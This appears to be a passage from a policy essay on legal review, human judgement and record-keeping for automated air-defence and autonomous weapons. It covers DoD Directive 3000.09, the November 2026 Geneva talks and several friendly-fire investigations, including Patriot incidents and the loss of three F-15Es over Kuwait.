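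It is less clear how such a review should treat a rule that crews can change. A lawyer may approve a gun for use against missiles at sea, and a crew may later load a statement that widens the set of targets it can engage. That changes the risk to civilians even though the gun is the same. The surroundings can change too, as when the army moved Patriot, which was intended for use in Europe, to the Gulf. A useful review would cover a range of settings and places, and identify which changes require a new review.

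American policy is moving towards faster reviews, at least for defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, signed on 28 September 2026. Under the memorandum, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. They must also use one another's test results.

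Ten days may be enough to read a fixed rule and its test report, but not to run new tests. Reusing test results from a quieter place is the greater danger, because someone has to recognise that a busy airport nearby is a material change.

The memorandum also assigns responsibility for delay. Each approval step must have an owner and a deadline, and an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, so a refusal would at least leave a record of who decided and why. These rules could matter as much as the faster reviews, because troops at Tower 22 had asked for better counter-drone equipment before the fatal attack there and not received it. Soldiers say the same happened before the fatal attack at Port Shuaiba.

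### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter issued in November 2012 as deputy secretary of defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, dates from January 2023. Its central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The Pentagon's summary of the 2023 version adds that people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

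The directive places weapons in three categories. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself after activation. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon does the same while a person watches and can stop it. Patriot is semi-autonomous or operator-supervised depending on its mode. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) considers the categories worth updating rather than replacing.

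Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive's 2023 text exempts supervised systems that defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against attacks that leave little time to respond or arrive in large numbers, provided they select objects, not people, as targets. That describes Phalanx and much of what Aegis and Patriot do. The exemption is reasonable because a crew without automatic defences might die in such an attack, and these weapons have been in service for decades. They must still meet the directive's requirements for testing and human judgement.

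However, the exemption depends on the weapon's intended target. In 2003, Patriot's automatic mode was meant for ballistic missiles, but it killed a pilot. Senior officials therefore don't have to review the class of weapon with the longest public record of such mistakes. The directive also excludes non-weapon systems, which seems to include a warning centre whose alarm only informs people.

Critics say the central requirement is too vague. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version explains what an "appropriate level" of judgement is or who determines it. It also noted that "shall" had become "will" throughout the policy, which a Pentagon official attributed to the department's style guide. Allies use similar phrases, such as Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care", both quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional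 education. An officer could satisfy any of these standards with a minute's careful checking or, perhaps, with a glance. The vagueness has some use, because an officer with six seconds to decide has to exercise a different kind of judgement from one with six minutes, but it makes a breach very hard to prove.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in September, and no new version seems to have appeared in public, though the Pentagon could have issued one without announcing it. The duties in the memorandum's accountability section concern censorship, surveillance and privacy, and the memorandum does not state who is responsible for a mistaken shot.

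Congress may write part of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee put the phrase about appropriate human judgement into its draft of the 2027 defence bill. The draft also refers to "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". If the provision became law, the Pentagon could no longer drop the requirement by rewriting its own directive, but it would still have to work out what "appropriate" means.

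### The Geneva talks of November 2026

Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for blocking treaty negotiations at the previous review conference, which agreed only to ten more days of talks.

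The next conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with another compromise. A group of government experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that a majority wanted binding rules but the United States and Russia opposed them, and that delegates chose the word "develop" because some would not accept "negotiate".

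The convention works by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. In October, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story, quotes a campaigner who described the Geneva result as "pushing the can down the road". The UN's disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. Her view is defensible, since the experts must now produce a text by a set date, but the states that resisted binding rules in November can resist them again in two years.

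The proposals would be less strict on existing air defences than on many other weapons. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. A ship's gun that fires only at missiles would probably be among the restricted ones, but much depends on whether negotiators apply "unpredictable" to the software or to the target. Nearly every fixed rule would pass if the word refers to the software, because a fixed rule always gives the same output for the same track. But the person who activates it may not know what it will fire at, or when. If the word refers to the target, the result would depend on how crowded the sky is, and a Patriot battery might pass in one place and fail in another.

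In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, Human Rights Watch and two other groups warned that autonomous weapons erode accountability. A treaty could help by requiring states to keep records of automatic engagements. States that use fixed-rule systems could do this with little new technology.

### Rule, record and disclosure

"Transparency" may mean that engineers can read a rule, that a force keeps a record of what happened, or that the public learns about it. A force can have any of these without the others.

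If a rule is readable, people can work out what the computer would do with a given track, but not what track it received. In 1991, for example, engineers could read Patriot's software, but the American batteries kept no recordings.

A useful record of an automatic shot would contain the track's fields, including blanks and the age of each value, the rules that were active, the engagement mode and who had set it, and every approval or veto. A ship that saved 100 bytes of this data per second on each of 200 tracks would produce only about 1.7 gigabytes a day. The record should also include some raw radar data, although this takes far more space. Without it, investigators of a case like the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown would find only a track labelled "ballistic missile" and could not tell whether it came from the aircraft or from interference.

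With both the rule and the record, engineers can rerun the decision, changing one value at a time. For the fighter in the table, they would find that a correct IFF reply would have given a no-go, and that a speed of 340 metres per second would have sent the track to an officer. Most people cannot explain their own split-second decisions this fully.

Public disclosure depends on officials, not on software.

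| Case | Rule | Record | What the public received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhahran, 1991 | Readable by engineers | No American recordings | A detailed audit report the next year |
| RAF Tornado, 2003 | Criteria known to the inquiry | Flight recorder and witnesses | A summary after 14 months |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | A person decided | Enough to reconstruct the minutes | A redacted report after a year |
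| Three F-15Es, 2026 | Unclear whether one was involved | Not published | A short statement |
| Port Shuaiba, 2026 | Apparently no track to examine | Sworn statements | A redacted copy, through the press |

Even general policy can be hard to obtain. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The new version describes future systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it. It is not classified, but the latest edition available to the public is from 2018. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That may be true of its learned models, but Phalanx, which is also automated, has selected and struck targets by itself for decades.

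### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The loss of three American F-15Es on 2 March 2026 shows how quickly people fill a gap in the public record. CENTCOM, the American command responsible for the region, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) but did not name the weapon.

On 5 March, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported that "the general consensus" blamed a Kuwaiti Patriot missile, and mentioned the fratricides of 2003. But it called the theory puzzling, since an F-15 looks very different from a ballistic missile on radar, and cited reports that blamed a fighter instead.

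Those reports now look stronger. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, people familiar with the case said on 3 March that ground-based missiles were no longer the leading theory. A former fighter pilot said the survival of all six crew members suggested a heat-seeking missile with a small warhead, fired from behind. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relays a Wall Street Journal account that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace.

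No official finding on the cause seems to be public. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported in September that the Congressional Research Service listed the three aircraft as lost to friendly fire, and that experts who studied images thought an F/A-18 had hit at least one of them. It added that the reasons for the mistaken identification were still not fully known.

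If a pilot fired, the case is not evidence against automatic rules, and it is a warning against assuming that a human decision would be safer. A pilot who shot down three friendly aircraft in one engagement would have repeated an error much as a fixed rule does. Automation could still have contributed, for instance if a ground system had labelled the jets as hostile and sent that label to the fighter. Only the record could settle this, and until somebody publishes it, commanders outside the investigation cannot know whether to change Patriot's settings, the IFF equipment or pilot training.

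### No blame at Port Shuaiba

The Army's investigation of the drone strike that killed six soldiers at Port Shuaiba the day before raises the opposite problem, a decision that nobody seems to have made. *Army investigation into deadly Kuwait attack stops short of assigning blame* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the investigators blamed nobody and recommended no discipline, despite allegations that the deaths were preventable.

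A report can be good without assigning blame. International rules make prevention the only aim of civil air accident investigations, partly because witnesses speak more freely when they do not fear punishment. This works in aviation because investigators normally publish their findings and courts can consider blame separately, but the Army has not published its Port Shuaiba report.

Responsibility for a wrong no-go is also harder to trace than for a wrong go. After a wrong shot, investigators can work back from the launcher through the mode, the rule and the people. At Port Shuaiba, no rule appears to have received a track, so the decisions that mattered were which equipment to send and whether to tell people it was safe to leave the bunkers. Those were ordinary command decisions, and the technology did not prevent the Army from saying who made them.

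### The case for secrecy

Armed forces have good reasons to hide some of this information. An enemy who knows a rule's limits can design an attack around them, for example by slowing a missile down. IFF codes lose their value once an enemy has them, and a map of where radar coverage is poor would help drone pilots avoid detection. If the Army explained exactly why its sensors missed the drone at Port Shuaiba, Iran would learn which drones can evade them and could build more.

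The argument is weaker for facts that the enemy already has, such as Iran's knowledge that its drone reached the building. It weakens further once engineers have repaired a fault, which is why Congress's auditors could describe Patriot's clock in detail a year after Dhahran. Secrecy also does military harm. British investigators had trouble getting American technical data after the Tornado was shot down, and crews may die because an ally did not disclose a fault.

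Forces can keep a rule's limits secret and still disclose how the rule was used. Inspectors and legislators with security clearance could see the thresholds and the raw data. The public could learn which kind of weapon fired, in which mode, whether a person approved the shot, whether anyone had reported the fault before, and which office must correct it. The Ministry of Defence's summary on the Tornado gave most of this information without publishing any of the limits in Patriot's criteria. In the case of the F-15Es, Iran would learn very little from an official statement on whether a pilot or a missile battery fired.
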